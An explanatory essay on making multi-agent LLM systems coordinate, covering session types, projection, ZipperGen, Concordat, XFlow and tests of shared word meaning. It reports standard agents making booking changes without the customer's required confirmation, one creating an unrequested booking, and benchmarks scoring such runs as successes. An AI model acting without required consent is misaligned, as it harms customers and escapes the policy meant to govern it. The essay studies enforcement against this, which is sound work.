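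Adapters take less work than an IR because they only describe a format and don't translate it, though each format needs its own adapter. But the broker can't determine whether a sentence in the policy and a line in the settings mean the same thing, and Huang leaves matching atoms across languages as an open problem. The reference implementations are for TypeScript and Python, which already have syntax trees, so they are a weak test of adapters for documents. The main benchmark has 20 scenarios, and Huang claims only that the approach is feasible.

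This objection is strong against a single tree for all of an organisation's work, but much weaker against a small tree language for one purpose. A shop could define nodes for refunds, exchanges and emails without first working out how to represent its entire returns policy. COVENANT and the Joern form are both limited in this way, and both do worse when a task needs something the designer left out, such as a loop.

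### What the leaves mean

The planning agent and the payments agent could have identical copies of the refund tree, pass all three checks and execute `only-if` in the same way, yet still disagree about whether "unopened" means sealed or unused. The tree doesn't break "unopened" into parts, so the software can compare only the word itself.

The Joern form has the same weakness. When the user asked about a database query, the model had to infer that the program performs it by calling a function named `execute`, and the schema would have accepted any other function name. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because the theorem prover has a definition for every symbol and applies it consistently. This difference is one reason to be cautious about extending AoA's results to refunds.

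The shop could use a more precise leaf, such as `seal_intact`, but somebody would still have to decide whether it applies to a box that customs officers have cut open and taped shut. Adding definitions introduces new leaves that raise the same question, so at some point the shop has to give both agents the same parcels and compare their answers.

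## The view that a protocol should fix the order of messages

Two agents that share a schema, a tree and a definition of "unopened" can still refund Lee twice if the planning agent's harness resends the instruction after a timeout. Nothing in the second copy shows that the first was already carried out, so advocates of protocols want the harness to check each message against what has already happened in the exchange.

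### Agents that wait for each other

Agents can also fail by sending nothing. Suppose the payments agent won't pay until the warehouse agent has put the headphones back in stock, and the warehouse agent won't restock them until Lee has been paid. Each would send a valid message if the other went first, so neither sends one, which computer scientists call a *deadlock*.

Language models don't reliably avoid such standoffs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested them on the Dining Philosophers, a problem in which five agents sit around a table with five forks and each needs the two forks beside it to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously without talking, deadlock rates ranged from 25 per cent of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13 per cent of runs.

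Gemini's deadlock rate fell to zero when the prompt told every second agent to reach for the right fork first, and also when the agents had three rounds of discussion before each move. With only one round, it was 87 per cent. The test counts any moment when all the forks are taken and nobody can eat, even though an agent could still put its fork down, so these rates overstate permanent deadlocks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents were competing for forks, not waiting for messages, but a rule about who goes first can prevent both kinds of deadlock.

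### Session types for two agents

A session type states such a rule in a form that software can check. Here are the two sides of a simple refund exchange, leaving out the contents of the messages:

```
Planning agent:  !refund . ( ?receipt . end  &  ?refusal . end )
Payments agent:  ?refund . ( !receipt . end  ⊕  !refusal . end )
```

An exclamation mark means "send", a question mark means "receive", and a full stop means "then". The symbol ⊕ marks a choice this agent makes, and & marks one the other agent makes. The two types are *dual*, which means that wherever one agent sends, the other receives, and wherever one chooses, the other is ready for either choice.

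Once the payments agent has sent a receipt, the agent's type is `end`, so the harness can reject a second `refund` if it recognises that the duplicate belongs to the same session. If the retry opens a new session, which allows a refund at the start, Lee gets paid again. The shop could prevent this by allowing only one refund session per order.

### Three agents and projection

Types for each pair of agents are not enough when three or more take part. Yoshida and Gheri, in *A Very Gentle Introduction to Multiparty Session Types*, show this with a customer, a travel agency and a hotel. The same problem can occur in the shop, if the planning agent asks the warehouse to inspect the parcel, the warehouse reports to the payments agent, and the payments agent sends a receipt to the planning agent. A *global type* describes the whole exchange:

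```
Planning → Warehouse : inspect .
Warehouse → Payments : report .
Payments → Planning : receipt . end
```

Suppose a developer makes the planning agent wait for the receipt before it sends the inspection request. The planning agent still sends one request to the warehouse and receives one receipt from the payments agent, so it obeys both two-party types. But the warehouse is waiting for the request, the payments agent is waiting for the report, and the planning agent is waiting for the receipt, so none of them can proceed.

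*Projection* avoids this by deriving each agent's *local type* from the global one. The planning agent's local type is "send `inspect` to the warehouse, then receive `receipt` from the payments agent", which rules out the faulty program. In general, suppose that agent $p$ sends agent $q$ one of several messages $\ell_i$, and the exchange then continues as $G_i$. The projection onto an agent $r$ is

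$$
\bigl(p \to q : \{\ell_i . G_i\}\bigr)\!\upharpoonright r =
\begin{cases}
\bigoplus_i\, q!\ell_i . (G_i\!\upharpoonright r) & \text{if } r = p,\\[2pt]
\&_i\; p?\ell_i . (G_i\!\upharpoonright r) & \text{if } r = q,\\[2pt]
\bigsqcap_i\, (G_i\!\upharpoonright r) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The sender chooses which message to send, and the receiver has to be ready for any of them. The last line covers agents that don't see the message. The symbol $\sqcap$ merges what such an agent would do in each case into one local type, which is possible if the agent does the same thing in every case or can use a message it receives later to tell which case applies.

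Sometimes no merged type exists. Suppose the planning agent tells the payments agent either to refund or to exchange the headphones, and the warehouse must then send the payments agent a restocking note for a refund or a dispatch note for an exchange. The warehouse cannot tell which note to send, so the projection is undefined. The designer has to add a message that tells the warehouse which option was chosen.

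If every agent's program fits its projection of one global type, the system never gets stuck, meaning it can always take another step unless it has finished. The proof applies to programs that a type checker has examined. A type checker cannot examine a language model, so developers who want the guarantee have to put the order of messages into code around the model.

### A typed language for wiring agents together

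One way to do this is to write the connections between agents in a language with its own type checker. Waites (2026) presents one, called plumbing, in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, a guest post on the mathematics blog *The n-Category Café*. Each channel carries a stream of values of one type, and each agent has typed inputs and outputs. Simple components duplicate a stream, merge two streams, transform values or filter them out. A *barrier* waits until it has one value from each of two streams and passes them on as a pair. Before anything runs, the compiler checks that every output fits the input it feeds and, within limits, looks for deadlocks. In λ_A, by contrast, every model has the same type, so a developer can connect agents in any order.

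In one example, a composer agent drafts a job application letter, a checker compares it with the applicant's documents, and a critic judges whether it is compelling. The critic is not supposed to see the documents. Waites says the types enforce this restriction, because the critic accepts only the checker's verdicts. But a verdict includes free-text commentary as well as the draft, and the checker could quote the documents in the commentary, because the wiring restricts only which agents can write to the critic.

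Plumbing also supports session types. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) uses one to shorten an agent's conversation history when its context fills up. A controller pauses the agent, requests its memory, replaces it with a summary and lets the agent resume, waiting for a reply after each command. The compiler turns this protocol into a chain of barriers, so that no step starts before the previous one has finished.

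In a test, the protocol worked and every message arrived in the right order, but the agent still misunderstood one of them. It denied that anyone had shortened its history, and explained the summary as a briefing supplied at the start of the conversation. When the harness added a count of past shortenings to the agent's context, the agent answered correctly.

### How ZipperGen derives each agent's program

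ZipperGen applies projection to whole agent systems. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, base it on a standard kind of diagram that shows each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow. A developer writes one *global workflow*, and the software derives a local program for each agent. A workflow $P$ can take any of these forms:

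| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | Do nothing |
| $\text{msg } A(x) \to B(y)$ | $A$ sends $x$, and $B$ stores it as $y$ |
| $\text{act } A : y = f(x)$ | $A$ performs an action $f$ and stores the result |
| $P_1 ; P_2$ | $P_1$, then $P_2$ |
| $\text{if } c@B \text{ then } P_\top \text{ else } P_\bot$ | $B$ decides which branch to follow |
| $\text{while } c@B \text{ do } P_{\text{body}} \text{ exit } P_{\text{exit}}$ | $B$ decides whether to repeat the body |

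An action can be a model call, a tool call or a person's decision. ZipperGen checks only the types of its inputs and outputs. Every condition has a named decider, which must hold the information the condition refers to. In the shop, `seal_intact@Warehouse` would mean that the warehouse decides whether the seal is intact, based on its own record.

To project a conditional decided by $B$, ZipperGen first finds every other agent that takes part in either branch. If $\mathcal{L}(P)$ is the set of agents in a workflow $P$, these are

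$$R = \bigl(\mathcal{L}(P_\top) \cup \mathcal{L}(P_\bot)\bigr) \setminus \{B\}.$$

$B$'s program evaluates the condition, sends the outcome to every agent in $R$ and continues with its own part of the chosen branch. Each agent in $R$ waits for this *control message* before it follows the same branch. Agents outside $R$ skip the conditional. Loops work the same way, with a control message for each round. Because ZipperGen adds these messages automatically, projection never fails as it did for the uninformed warehouse. This adds traffic, since each decision requires a message to every agent in $R$.

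### A result that overtakes a critique

Bollig and colleagues use the following workflow to show why agents need control messages:

1. The planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs a review.
2. If so, it sends the plan to a human reviewer, who sends a critique to the orchestrator. Otherwise, the planner records that it skipped the review.
3. In both cases, the planner sends the plan to the executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator.
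4. The orchestrator writes a summary based on the critique, if there is one, and the result.

The planner doesn't wait for the review before it contacts the executor, so the reviewer and the executor may work at the same time. If the executor finishes first and the orchestrator handles messages as they arrive, the orchestrator will take the result and may write the summary without the critique. It can't wait for a critique every time, because none will come if the planner skipped the review.

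ZipperGen adds a control message from the planner, and the orchestrator's local program becomes:

```
receive decision from Planner
if decision is "review":
    receive critique from Reviewer
receive result from Executor
write summary
```

The executor's result can still arrive first, but it stays in its queue until the orchestrator has read the critique. The executor needs no control message, because its work is the same in both branches.

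However, the executor may carry out the plan before the reviewer has read it, because the workflow uses the critique in the summary but doesn't make the executor wait for it. If the plan were a refund, the executor could send the money before the reviewer objected. To prevent this, the developer would have to put the payment after the review in the global workflow, and ZipperGen would then preserve that order.

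### What the theorems guarantee

Let $[\![P]\!]$ be the set of complete runs that a global workflow $P$ allows, and $[\![\mathcal{D}_P]\!]$ the complete runs of the local programs derived from it. The function $\text{erase}$ removes the control messages from a run. The first theorem says that, apart from these messages, the two sets match:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{for every } M \in [\![P]\!] \text{ there is an } \hat{M} \in [\![\mathcal{D}_P]\!] \text{ with } \text{erase}(\hat{M}) = M,\\
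&\text{and } \text{erase}(\hat{M}) \in [\![P]\!] \text{ for every } \hat{M} \in [\![\mathcal{D}_P]\!].
\end{aligned}
$$

So the local programs can do everything the workflow allows, and any run they complete does nothing else. The second result is freedom from deadlock, which means that any partial run of the local programs can be extended to a complete one.

Bollig and colleagues formalised all their definitions and checked all their results in Lean, a proof checker. The proofs cover the formal language and its projection, but not the Python code that implements them. The first theorem also assumes that ordinary messages never use the labels reserved for control messages.

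The guarantee also assumes that every loop eventually stops and every action returns. A model call that never returns would leave the other agents waiting, even though the workflow is free of deadlock in this sense. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work.

The theorems also don't cover what the models write or whether the task succeeds. A reviewer could approve a bad plan, or the payments agent could take "unopened" to mean "unused", and both theorems would still hold.

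### Concordat and the tools a model can see

In ZipperGen, the local program decides when to call a model. Many customer service agents work the other way around, with the model choosing the next tool and a sentence in its prompt telling it which order to follow. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, describes a Python library that turns such rules into a protocol for a single agent. Formally, the protocol is

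$$P = (S, A, s_0, F, \delta), \qquad \delta : S \times A \rightharpoonup 2^S.$$

Here $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ a finite set of actions, $s_0$ the initial state and $F$ the set of final states. For each state and each action allowed in it, $\delta$ gives the possible next states. Sikaroudi's example happens to be a refund agent:

| State | Allowed action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified or denied |
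| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | A person approves or rejects it | Refunded or denied |

Concordat accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no further actions.
3. Every allowed action leads to at least one state.
4. The agent can reach every state from the initial one.
5. The agent can reach a final state from every state.

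The last condition ensures that the agent always has a legal way to finish, though the model may not take it.

On each turn, the harness gives the model only the tools allowed in the current state. It doesn't list the tool for proposing a refund until the model has verified the customer's identity. If the model calls that tool anyway, the harness returns an error message and doesn't run it. In the first live test, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt and a list of the allowed actions to every tool result.

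Developers can extend an agent by writing a *subclass*, which inherits its tools and can add new ones. Concordat checks whether the subclass could bypass the original protocol. It examines the subclass's possible runs, ignoring the new actions. The remaining actions must form a sequence that the original allows, and whenever the subclass enters one of the original's states, the original must also be able to be in that state at that point. If a developer added an `instant_refund` tool that led directly from "start" to "refunded", Concordat would reject the subclass and name the missing steps. A subclass also can't let the model make a decision assigned to a person.

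The check compares the names of states and actions, and doesn't examine what a new tool does. A tool that paid Lee and left the agent in the "start" state would pass under Sikaroudi's definition, because it skips no state of the original protocol. Somebody still has to review any new tool that can move money.

### Airline customers who refuse to say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The Concordat agent could look up information at any time, but it had the tools for changing bookings only when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". The standard agent always had all the tools, and its prompt included the rule.

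When the customers cooperated, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule on all 50 tasks, with or without Concordat. Sikaroudi then told the customers to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, by saying something like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
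| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

In one gpt-4.1 run, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights refused to confirm, and the standard agent created a booking nobody had asked for. The Concordat agent asked again, got a yes and made the right change.

Sikaroudi acknowledges that the design guarantees the zeros, because the same test for "yes" controls the tools and counts the violations. The evidence that the rule needs enforcing comes from the standard agent. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of its unconfirmed changes and found only two that could pass for consent, both containing "go ahead" but no "yes".

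The keyword test is also a poor measure of consent. It would accept "yes, but not that one", and a yes unlocks every tool that changes bookings, not just the one needed for the change the agent described. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

The difference in tasks passed was not statistically significant for either model, though the samples are too small to rule out that Concordat modestly lowers the pass rate. With Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed, and the Concordat agent passed 6 that the standard agent failed. In 11 of those 13, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals, while the standard agent had made the change without permission. Sikaroudi then told the Concordat agent that pushback was not a reason to transfer a customer. It transferred fewer customers than the standard agent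 in the gpt-4.1 test, but the model had changed as well as the prompt, so the instruction may not be the reason.

The benchmark's own score missed many violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full reward, because the bookings ended up as expected. A test that checks only outcomes can't detect a missing confirmation if the customer would have agreed anyway.

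Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between success and compliance when they tested *XFlow*, another system that enforces protocols. Without XFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 99.1 per cent of telecom support tasks but followed the policy in only 63.7 per cent. With XFlow, both figures were 100 per cent. Compliance rose in all six combinations of two models and three domains, while task success changed by between −2.3 and +4.1 percentage points. Compliance stayed below 100 per cent in three of the six, so here the enforcement can't have been identical to the measurement of compliance.

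One of the XFlow cases also shows a weakness in Concordat's keyword test. An airline agent asked whether a passenger's date of birth was still correct. The customer said yes and told it to just update the name, and the agent changed the booking. Li and colleagues count this as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date of birth, not the change to the booking, but Concordat would have unlocked the tools.

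### What a fixed order makes impossible

A protocol also excludes useful messages that its designer didn't foresee. If the payments agent can answer only with a receipt or a refusal, it can't ask whether the 50 dollars include postage. Agents that communicate in plain language can repair a misunderstanding by asking. The planning agent also can't cancel the refund if Lee decides to keep the headphones.

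The designer can add a question, an answer and a cancellation, but then has to decide when each is allowed. For example, a cancellation may be sent while the receipt is on its way, so the protocol has to specify what happens if the payments agent has already paid. This is tedious, but without a protocol the agents would have to improvise while Lee's money is at stake.

Some protocols are less rigid because they specify what each action depends on instead of fixing a single sequence. *Strabo* (2026) describes an adapter that tracks the state of an exchange and lists all the actions an agent may currently take. In the shop, a payment might depend on the warehouse's report, while the planning agent could email Lee at any time. XFlow leaves interpretation and wording to the models, and developers choose which rules the harness enforces. The airline results suggest starting with rules that protect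 against irreversible actions and that someone has an incentive to get around.

### Protocols that a model writes at run time

Bollig and colleagues offer another answer to rigidity, which is to let a model write a new global workflow at run time when nobody knows in advance which steps a task will need. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax, types and data flow, derives the local programs and runs them. The deadlock guarantee applies as it would to a workflow written by a person, and the model doesn't have to match every send with a receive itself.

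They tried this with an arithmetic expression, $(2-4)(2+3) + 3/(3-x)$, that the planning model had to split among three calculator agents. If the denominator was zero, the whole expression was supposed to equal 0. Six models each had ten runs, half with $x=2$ and half with $x=3$, and up to eight attempts per run. Two small Qwen models and GPT-4o mini never produced a workflow that ZipperGen accepted. GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded on its first attempt, but eventually produced ten valid workflows, nine of which gave the right answer.

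GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt every time, but only six of the workflows gave the right answer. The others set only the fraction to zero when $x=3$ and returned −10. These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the error came from misunderstanding what the zero rule applied to, which no check on the order of messages can detect.

A more serious risk for a shop is that a generated workflow could be free of deadlock but leave out the inspection. ZipperGen limits this risk by running the new workflow separately from the main one and, by default, allowing only a fixed sequence of actions from a list that the developer supplies. But if the list includes a payment, none of ZipperGen's structural checks requires an inspection before the payment.

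The harness could also compare each new workflow with an approved protocol, much as Concordat compares a subclass with the original, though Concordat does this only for a single agent's protocol. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) comes closer to what a group of agents would need. It uses multiparty session types to guide a model in writing *refinements*, which are protocols that can replace an existing one without disrupting the other participants. Between 95.6 and 99.5 per cent of the results were valid, so a harness would still have to check each one before using it. A planner could then rearrange the emails to Lee but couldn't move the payment ahead of the warehouse's report.

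## The view that shared meaning must be tested from outside

A protocol can make the payments agent wait for the warehouse's report, but the report only helps if both agents use "unopened" with the same meaning. Some researchers think no format, tree or order of messages can guarantee this, and somebody has to check it by observing what the agents do. Their argument goes back to the 1990s, when programmers wrote agents by hand and several groups were trying to design a standard language for them.

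### KQML and the FIPA rule on informing

The first widely used agent language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. It came out of a project on sharing knowledge between programs that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started around 1990. If the warehouse agent used KQML to answer a question about Lee's parcel, its message might look like this:

```
(tell
  :sender       warehouse
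  :receiver     payments
  :in-reply-to  parcel-query-7
  :language     Prolog
  :ontology     returns
  :content      "unopened(item_A1042)")
```

The first word of a KQML message is the *performative*, which states what the sender is doing with the content, such as telling, asking or subscribing. The `language` field names the notation of the content, and the `ontology` field names the vocabulary that defines its terms. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) explains that KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends. The software can therefore route and deliver a message about an unopened item without a definition of "unopened".

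The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body made up of companies and universities, published a similar language in 1997 and gave each kind of message a formal meaning. For agent $i$ to inform agent $j$ of a statement $\varphi$, the conditions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{precondition:}\quad & B_i\varphi \,\wedge\, \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)\\
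\text{intended effect:}\quad & B_j\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$, $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ has a definite belief about it either way, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ is uncertain about it. The sender must therefore believe the statement and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The second line is the effect the sender hopes for. The receiver need not believe the message, and its reaction does not affect whether the sender obeyed the standard.

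Under this rule, the warehouse agent may report that the headphones are unopened only if it believes they are. It must not repeat the report once it thinks the payments agent has accepted it, even though a second confirmation might be useful before any money is sent.

### Singh's case against beliefs

Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could test whether an agent obeyed such rules. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, develops the objection into an alternative. The argument runs roughly as follows:

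1. Agents built by different companies need a standard so that they can rely on one another's messages. This only works if an outsider can tell when an agent breaks the standard.
2. FIPA's rule depends on what the sender believes, and an outsider usually can't look inside another company's agent.
3. Seeing the code wouldn't settle the question, because no theory determines which beliefs an arbitrary program has.
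4. The meaning of a message must therefore rest on something public. Singh proposes the *commitments* that the message creates.

The third step applies especially to language models, because they have no list of beliefs that an auditor could read. The fourth step draws on how people treat language in institutions. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they intended, and a shopper who presses "submit" has authorised a charge.

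A commitment has a debtor, who makes it, a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it, and a context, which is the group whose rules apply. In simplified form, Singh's main definitions are:

| Message from $x$ to $y$ | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Inform | $x$ answers to $y$ for the truth of the statement |
| Promise | $x$ will bring something about |
| Request | $y$ will bring something about, if $y$ is bound to accept such requests from $x$ |
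| Forbid | $y$ will not bring something about, if $x$ has the authority to forbid it |

The sender also claims to be sincere and to be entitled to send the message. Singh concedes that outsiders can't reliably test sincerity, so the compliance test has to rely on the other claims.

An observer can then keep a running record of commitments. If the payments agent promises a refund by Friday and hasn't paid by then, the observer can tell that it has broken a commitment without knowing what it believed. This test differs from checking the order of messages. Venkatraman and Singh's *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999) treats coordination, or what agents do and when, as only the lowest level of interaction. If the shop has already bound itself to honour returns, the payments agent could pay before anyone sends a formal request. A fixed protocol would reject the exchange because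 no request came first, but the record of commitments would show that the agent had done what it owed.

But commitments don't define the words in a message. Suppose the warehouse agent reports "unopened" when the parcel's seal is broken but the headphones inside are unused. Whether the agent has broken its commitment depends on what "unopened" means. Singh would refer questions about a group's own rules to an authority within the group, which here would be the shop. The record shows which agent has to answer for a false report, but the agents may still disagree about whether the report was false.

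### When software can decide whether an agent conforms

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, states the problem formally. Let $\pi_i$ be the program of agent $i$, and let $L_C$ be a language whose semantics $[\![\ldots]\!]_C$ sets a condition that the sender of each message must satisfy. The *conformance problem* is to determine whether $\pi_i$ satisfies the condition every time it sends a message in $L_C$. Checking the syntax is trivial, and checking the meaning is ordinary program verification, provided that the condition refers to something a program has. FIPA's notion of belief does not refer to anything a program has, so conditions that use it can't be checked this way.

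Wooldridge's solution is to replace belief with a kind of knowledge defined by the state of the program. An agent's local state consists of its current position in the program and the values of its variables. The agent knows $\varphi$, written $K_i\varphi$, if $\varphi$ is true in every state of the whole system in which the agent's local state would be the same. The rule for informing becomes

$$\mathit{do}_i(\mathit{inform}_{i,j}(\varphi)) \Rightarrow K_i\varphi.$$

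His example is a program that sets $x$ to 5 and promises not to announce that $x$ is greater than 6 until $x$ equals 7. It then adds 1 repeatedly and makes the announcement once $x$ has passed 6. The code also contains a false announcement, that $x$ is not 5, but the program always skips that line. The program therefore conforms, though a tester who only searched the code for false statements would flag it.

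How hard it is to check conformance depends on the logic in which the conditions are written. According to a published summary of Wooldridge's earlier paper, *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), conformance is undecidable for FIPA's belief logic, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. For two simpler languages, whose meanings depend on program states, the problem is co-NP-complete. An algorithm can always decide whether a program conforms, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't, but the known methods may take exponential time in the worst case.

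Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, automated such a test for agents that store their beliefs as entries in memory. They used a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to test the claim that agent 1 believes $a = 10$ whenever it informs agent 2 that $a = 10$. The claim held for their example. When they deleted the line that gave agent 1 this belief and allowed agents to send messages without believing them, the model checker found the claim false. The method requires a finite system that takes no outside input while running.

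A language-model agent reads arbitrary text and has no such entries, so the method doesn't apply directly. But the shop could define "the warehouse agent knows that the seal is intact" as "the scan record lists the seal as intact", and the harness could block any report without a matching record. This would make FIPA's rule testable by defining the belief as a database record instead of a state of the model. It still wouldn't show how the payments agent interprets "unopened".

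### Why some designers keep mental states

Beliefs are still useful to people who build agents, despite the objection to using them as a public standard. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, use them to specify exactly how an incoming message changes an agent's memory. This works because AgentSpeak, the language they use, defines belief precisely. The shared language AIL was meant to provide a similar definition for several such languages. Their formal results cover only AgentSpeak agents, but they offer them as a model for other languages.

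Programmers may not follow the official definitions anyway. Labrou and colleagues expected that anyone whose agents had no explicit beliefs would rely on an intuitive understanding of words like "tell". Later practice seems to match this expectation, since JADE, a Java framework for building agents, offered FIPA's message types but didn't implement their belief conditions.

In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers with quite different approaches agreed that systems open to outside agents need publicly observable meanings, and that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for such systems. They still disagreed about how much commitments explain. Bentahar argued that beliefs and intentions remain important for deciding what to say. Dignum pointed out that a commitment doesn't determine what an agent will do next. Chopra replied that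 its purpose is instead to establish when an agent has failed to do what others were entitled to expect.

I think these positions are easier to combine than the debate suggests.

Prompting the warehouse agent to report only what it has checked restates FIPA's rule in plain English, and it may well make the reports more reliable. But the prompt isn't evidence that the agent obeyed it, so somebody still has to test the agent's behavior.

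### Testing a word on shared cases

Schoenegger and colleagues apply this kind of outside test to individual words. They borrow the idea of *stimulus meaning* from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, for whom it consisted of the situations that would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree. For "unopened", their procedure would work like this:

1. The shop collects a set of events, such as photographs and records of returned parcels, and gives each one a public identifier.
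2. Each agent judges every parcel separately. It can say that "unopened" applies, that it doesn't, or give a neutral answer. A tamper-evident public log records all the answers.
3. Software counts the parcels on which both agents gave a definite answer, $k$, and the contradictions among them, $c$.
4. It calculates an upper bound $u$ on the true rate of contradiction. It also calculates the *coverage*, which is $k$ divided by the number of parcels on which at least one agent gave a definite answer.
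5. The software certifies the term if $u$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$ and the coverage is high enough. For decisions on which the agents must agree, they then use only certified terms.

Anyone with access to the log can repeat the calculation. The upper bound is necessary because a small sample may contain no contradictions by luck. Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson bound, where $\hat p = c/k$ is the observed rate:

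$$
u = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2k} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k} + \dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{k}}.
$$

The value of $z$ depends on the desired confidence, and for 95 per cent it is about 1.645. If the agents never contradict each other, $\hat p$ is zero and the formula reduces to

$$u = \frac{z^2}{k + z^2}.$$

With a threshold of 5 per cent, $k$ must be at least $19z^2$, or about 51.4, so the shop needs 52 parcels on which both agents give a definite answer and never contradict each other. With one contradiction, it would need 87.

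### Results from simulations and a small model

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents with a vocabulary of six colour terms. Each run had 400 events for certification and 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. The threshold was 5 per cent and the confidence level was 95 per cent. Random noise changed a few answers.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
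|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

In 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings, the procedure certified nothing and left the agents with no approved vocabulary. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't help them communicate. The fall from 40.7 to 1.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the 1.8 per cent presumably describes only the other five runs.

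The test also rejected many sound terms. Because of noise, agents with identical meanings lost more than two of their six terms on average. Two agents that contradict each other on 2 per cent of parcels will get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction only about 35 per cent of the time. A shop that wants to keep such terms needs a sample large enough that a few contradictions don't rule them out.

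The second study used real language models. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to moderate online content. They trained each version on 150 examples, with different proportions of labels so that the two would diverge. They then tested six terms on 120 scenarios, with a threshold of 6 per cent, and only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 other scenarios, disagreement was 5.3 per cent with all six terms and 2.6 per cent with those two, a reduction of 51 per cent.

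This is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6 per cent is probably only one or two contradictions. The four rejected terms were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderation system can hardly do without. The study does show that developers can run the procedure on language models, and that it can separate terms on which two models agree from terms on which they may disagree.

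### Repeating the test as agents change

A certificate can go out of date when a developer updates one of the agents. Schoenegger and colleagues propose *recertification*, which repeats the test on recent events and removes any term that no longer passes. In a simulation with 50 time steps, they changed how one agent used a term at step 10. Without recertification, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. With recertification, disagreement returned to about 2 per cent, and the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5.

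The 4.6 per cent is an average over several terms, and it stayed below the 5 per cent threshold even though one term had become unreliable. A shop that monitored only its overall disagreement rate could miss the change, so it has to retest each term separately.

To recover a lost term, the agents can *renegotiate* it. The agent that has given the larger number of definite answers keeps its interpretation, the other agent adopts it, and both take the test again. In the simulation, this brought the vocabulary back to 4.0 terms. But the agent with more past answers isn't necessarily right. If the payments agent has judged more parcels, both agents would end up reading "unopened" as "unused", contrary to the returns policy. A shop would do better to choose the definition itself. Schoenegger and colleagues describe the method as a sketch.

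### How strong the guarantee is

Schoenegger and colleagues' theorem says that if a term passes at 95 per cent confidence, its true contradiction rate is below the threshold with at least 95 per cent probability. The Wilson bound doesn't quite deliver this, because it is an approximation. If two agents contradict each other on exactly 5 per cent of parcels, the chance of 52 comparisons without a contradiction is

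$$0.95^{52} \approx 0.069,$$

or 6.9 per cent instead of the promised 5. An exact calculation requires 59 clean comparisons, since $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.048. The difference is small, and seven more parcels remove it.

The wording of the theorem is a bigger problem, because the calculation limits how often a bad term will pass, not how many of the passing terms are bad. Suppose every term in a vocabulary has a true contradiction rate of 6 per cent. About 2.6 per cent of them would pass 59 comparisons without a contradiction, and all of those certificates would be wrong. The share of correct certificates therefore depends on how well the agents agreed to begin with, which testing a single term can't establish.

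Testing many terms also increases the chance of a mistake. If a shop tests 20 terms that all have a true contradiction rate of 5 per cent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. To keep the chance of any false certificate below 5 per cent, the shop would need 117 clean comparisons for each term. The risk of disagreement also grows when a decision uses several terms, even if each is correctly certified. If a refund depends on three terms, each with a 5 per cent contradiction rate, the agents could disagree in up to 15 per cent of cases.

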